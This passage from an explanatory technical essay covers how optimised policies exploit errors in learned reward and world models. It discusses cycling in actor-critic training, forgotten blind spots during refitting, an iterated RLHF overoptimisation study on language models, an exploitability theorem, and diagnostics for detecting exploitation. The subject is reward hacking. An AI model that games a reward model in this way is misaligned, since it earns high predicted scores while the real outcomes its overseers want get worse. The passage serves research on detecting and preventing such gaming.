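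The cycling disappears if the policy instead follows the total derivative, which accounts for how the critic will respond. For example, at θ = w = 0.5, the critic predicts a reward of 0.25 when the true reward is −0.05. The ordinary update raises θ at a rate of 0.5 because the critic's prediction increases with θ. Following the total derivative lowers θ at a rate of 0.8 because, once corrected, the critic's prediction will decrease with θ.

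Accounting for the penalty's best response also helps in the θψ game. With damping of 0.5, a policy that does this is about 0.000003 from the equilibrium after 100 steps, compared with 0.14 for a policy that doesn't.

Zheng and colleagues proved local convergence when the leader learns more slowly than the follower. They also tested leader-follower versions of three standard actor-critic algorithms on simulated control tasks. With the policy as leader, these versions did at least as well as the originals and often much better. On a pole-balancing task, a policy whose updates accounted for the critic's response, with one critic update per policy update, outperformed an ordinary policy with 80.

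Making the critic the leader worked less well than making the policy the leader. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a critic's squared error usually has a clear minimum, which makes its best response easier to approximate than the policy's. The gain was also smaller for an algorithm that already rewards the policy for varied actions. That reward seems to act like the damping term, but on the policy's side.

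### Forgetting a blind spot

Refitting on real outcomes can also lead to cycles, for a simpler reason. In the worked example, action A scores 0.9 and has a true reward of 1.0, while action B scores 2.8 but has a true reward of −2.0. We can add a second blind spot, action D, with a true reward of −1.0. The model predicts 2.5 for D with u = 0.2, so D scores 2.3.

Suppose each refit starts from scratch and uses only the original records and the trials from the latest round. After the policy tries B, the refit corrects the prediction for B, and the policy switches to D. The next refit corrects the prediction for D, but the trial of B is no longer in the data. The prediction for B returns to 3.0, and the policy prefers B again.

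| Round | Latest trials only: action | Reward | All trials kept: action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −2.0 | B | −2.0 |
| 2 | D | −1.0 | D | −1.0 |
| 3 | B | −2.0 | A | 1.0 |
| 4 | D | −1.0 | A | 1.0 |

Keeping a limited number of recent rounds only delays the problem. If the designer keeps the last five, the policy settles on A in round 3. By the end of round 6, the trial of B has dropped out of the data, so the policy tries B again in round 7 and D in round 8.

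Keeping all the old trials is safe here because a real outcome remains true whichever policy produced it. Old trials can mislead the model if the environment changes, though, as in Rajeswaran and colleagues' forearm test. Old samples are less useful to a GAN's discriminator, which has to compare the data with the current generator's output.

Pooling the data from all rounds requires more computation. If every round adds the same amount of data, ten rounds of refitting process 55 rounds' worth in total, compared with 10 if each refit uses only the latest. By the tenth round, the latest trials also make up only a tenth of the data, so a model too small to fit everything may largely fail to learn a new exploit. Keeping every trial on which the model was badly wrong and only a sample of the others might reduce the computation.

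### Four rounds of simulated human feedback

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested these choices on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a language model against a reward model. The iterated version, which they ran for four rounds, collects new comparisons of the latest model's responses and trains a new reward model in every round.

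The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million in most experiments and 160 million in others. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than people, supplied all the preference labels and measured the results. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose between them. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a small penalty for drifting from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues scored it on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps.

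Each configuration had eight random seeds, except one that had four because of limited computing power. One run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus 18 hours for scoring by the gold model.

They compared three ways of using the preference data while keeping the rest of the procedure the same:

- training the reward model on the latest round only;
- pooling the data from all rounds;
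- taking an equal sample from each round, so that the total stayed the size of one round.

Pooling, sampling and using the latest round all greatly improved on a single round. After one round, the gold score became negative once the policy had drifted about 200 nats from its starting version, but after four rounds it stayed positive at that distance. Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling was only slightly better than using the latest round.

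This suggests that forgetting was not the main reason for pooling's advantage. Sampling also kept examples from every round, but by the fourth round it trained on a quarter as much data as pooling. If remembering old exploits mattered most, sampling should have come closer to pooling. Wolf and colleagues also point to pooling's larger dataset, since earlier work found that more data reduces overoptimisation. However, a quarter of each round's data may be too little to retain the old corrections, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

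Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds did not clearly beat using the latest model. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked much better and came close to matching pooling by the fourth round.

For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every design. The reward models had become more accurate on the responses the policies produced, but they could still be wrong about responses further from those.

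### Policies that could not recover

The policy's starting point in each round mattered as much as the data. The most reliable choice was to restart from the original model, which had trained only on example responses, and optimise it against the new reward model. The least reliable was to continue from the previous round's policy, which overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds.

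Wolf and colleagues link this failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy sometimes produces. If a policy gives a bad response with probability 0.999, a batch of 256 samples has a 23% chance of containing any other response. The new reward model may score the bad response correctly, but the policy rarely produces a better one for training to reinforce.

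They also tried starting each round from a blend of the weights from before and after the previous round's training. Performance improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward models, but this did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most. Restarting from the original model avoids the problem but discards any useful skills the policy learned in earlier rounds.

The simulated labels limit how far these results apply to human feedback. The gold model labels consistently, whereas people disagree with each other and with themselves. The gold model is also learned, so it makes errors, and a policy that produced responses it overrates would appear to have improved because the same model supplied the labels and the final scores. The models were small by current standards, and none of the experiments used an uncertainty penalty based on a novelty estimator.

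### When retraining reaches a stable point

Wolf and colleagues describe a possible end to the process, a *performatively stable* reward model. Retraining such a model on responses from the policy it produced would give the same model again. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses.

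The last condition usually fails. Suppose response A scores 0.90 and response B scores 0.89. Raising B's score by 0.02 can make a fully optimised policy switch from always giving A to always giving B. Penalising drift from the starting model and updating the policy in small steps both make the change more gradual, but neither guarantees that the condition holds.

A stable point isn't necessarily a good one, because the loop that settles on action A and never tries the better action C is also stable.

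### Can the model ever become safe to optimise?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if there are two policies that the model and the real environment rank in opposite orders. It proves that, on a sufficiently rich set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it gives every policy the same value or ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does.

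The proof assumes finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. It also assumes that policies choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. A set of these policies is "sufficiently rich" if it contains some policy and all policies whose probabilities differ slightly from it. The result therefore holds for the set of all these policies, for the nearly optimal ones alone, and for the nearly deterministic ones alone.

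The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its value in the model and in reality. If these directions differ anywhere in the set, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the original and changed policies have opposite orders in the model and in reality. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings must be identical. This is because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all the policies.

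The general theorem covers errors in rewards as well as in transitions, so a small version of the worked example can illustrate it. Suppose refitting has made the predictions for A and B exactly right at 1.0 and −2.0, but the model predicts 1.9 for C instead of 2.0. It still ranks the three actions correctly. Compare always choosing A with choosing C 76% of the time and B otherwise. The mixture earns 1.04, but the model predicts 0.96, so it wrongly ranks the mixture below A. That mistake loses only 0.04, and a policy that fully optimised the model would correctly choose C.

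The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the best policy in the model is bad, that training will find the misranked policies, or that the mistakes are large. A pessimistic model is usually exploitable in this sense too, because it is designed to underrate unfamiliar actions, some of which may be good. MOPO's lower bound can still protect the agent from a bad outcome.

The paper gives no general rule for a finite list of policies. It shows that for some tasks, no model both ranks the policies imperfectly and is unexploitable. But in its counterexample, every possible transition model ranks the three policies correctly, so exploitation can't occur.

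### How much error a model can afford

The paper also defines a relaxed version that ignores small mistakes. A model is ε-exploitable if it and the real environment disagree about two policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions at any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model is not ε-exploitable if

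1/(1−γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. The simpler condition 1/(1−γ) < √(ε/δ) is also sufficient. The table shows the smallest ε that the theorem can guarantee under the exact condition.

| Largest model error δ | γ = 0.9 (maximum return 10) | γ = 0.99 (maximum return 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 90.8 |
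| 0.01 | 0.83 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.98 |

With a long horizon, even a 1% error allows a mistake of half the maximum return. The bound is tight in the worst case but can be very loose for a particular model. In one of the paper's small examples, the largest actual disagreement was 0.66, while the bound was 8.79.

Refitting can lower δ and so allow longer planning, but only if it corrects the model's largest error over all states and actions. Data from the current policy may make the model nearly perfect on the states that policy visits while leaving an error of 1 on some action it never takes. The guarantee then hardly improves, even if the current policy is doing well. This is a limit of the guarantee, since an error does no harm until some policy reaches it. δ also cannot be measured without knowing the true environment.

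Refitting can end when the current policy no longer finds errors that matter, even though the model still has errors elsewhere. In the example with B and D, this takes two rounds because there are only two blind spots and the designer keeps every outcome. A robot or a language model may have too many blind spots to list, and refitting may have to resume if a stronger optimiser finds ones that the previous policy missed.

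### Signs of convergence and failure

The most direct sign of convergence is a small gap between the current policy's predicted and real returns, measured on fresh runs after training. The gap should stay small for several rounds, because a cycle can pass close to a solution before moving away. Average scores can hide rare failures, so the designer also needs real labels for a random sample of the states the policy visits. The real return should also level off. If it levels off while the predicted return keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting the model.

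Wolf and colleagues also used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, after rescaling both. It rose again as the policies moved far from their starting point, especially in the first round, revealing errors that the average scores missed. But it doesn't measure whether the two models score each response alike. If one model scores two responses 0 and 1 and the other scores them 1 and 0, the distributions match even though the rankings are opposite. Reward models trained only on the latest data had a consistently low discrepancy in the final round, yet policies trained with pooled data had higher gold scores.

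The designer can detect forgetting by keeping the policies from all earlier rounds and scoring each one in the newest model, which needs no new labels. In the example with B and D, the refit on the latest trials raises the predicted score of the first round's policy from −2.1 back to 2.8, so the designer can see that B has reopened before another policy trains on it. The designer can also use a fixed set of old exploits for this check.

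Regular swings in the penalty at a fixed set of states suggest cycling. If the swings grow, the designer can add damping, slow the policy's updates or reduce the adversary's weight. Very large negative values or rapidly growing gradients, like those in RAMBO's runs with large adversarial weights, are reasons to stop the run. A sharp fall in the variety of the policy's actions is a reason to restart from an earlier policy, since refitting the score may come too late.

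A search that stops finding exploits, as Adv-RM's did after two rounds, is weaker evidence. Running several searches from different starting points makes the test harder to pass. The designer should also compare the saved policies on real outcomes before choosing one, since the last may not be the best. If human judges or a gold model supplied the training labels, some of these checks should use a different judge, because the original would repeat its mistakes.
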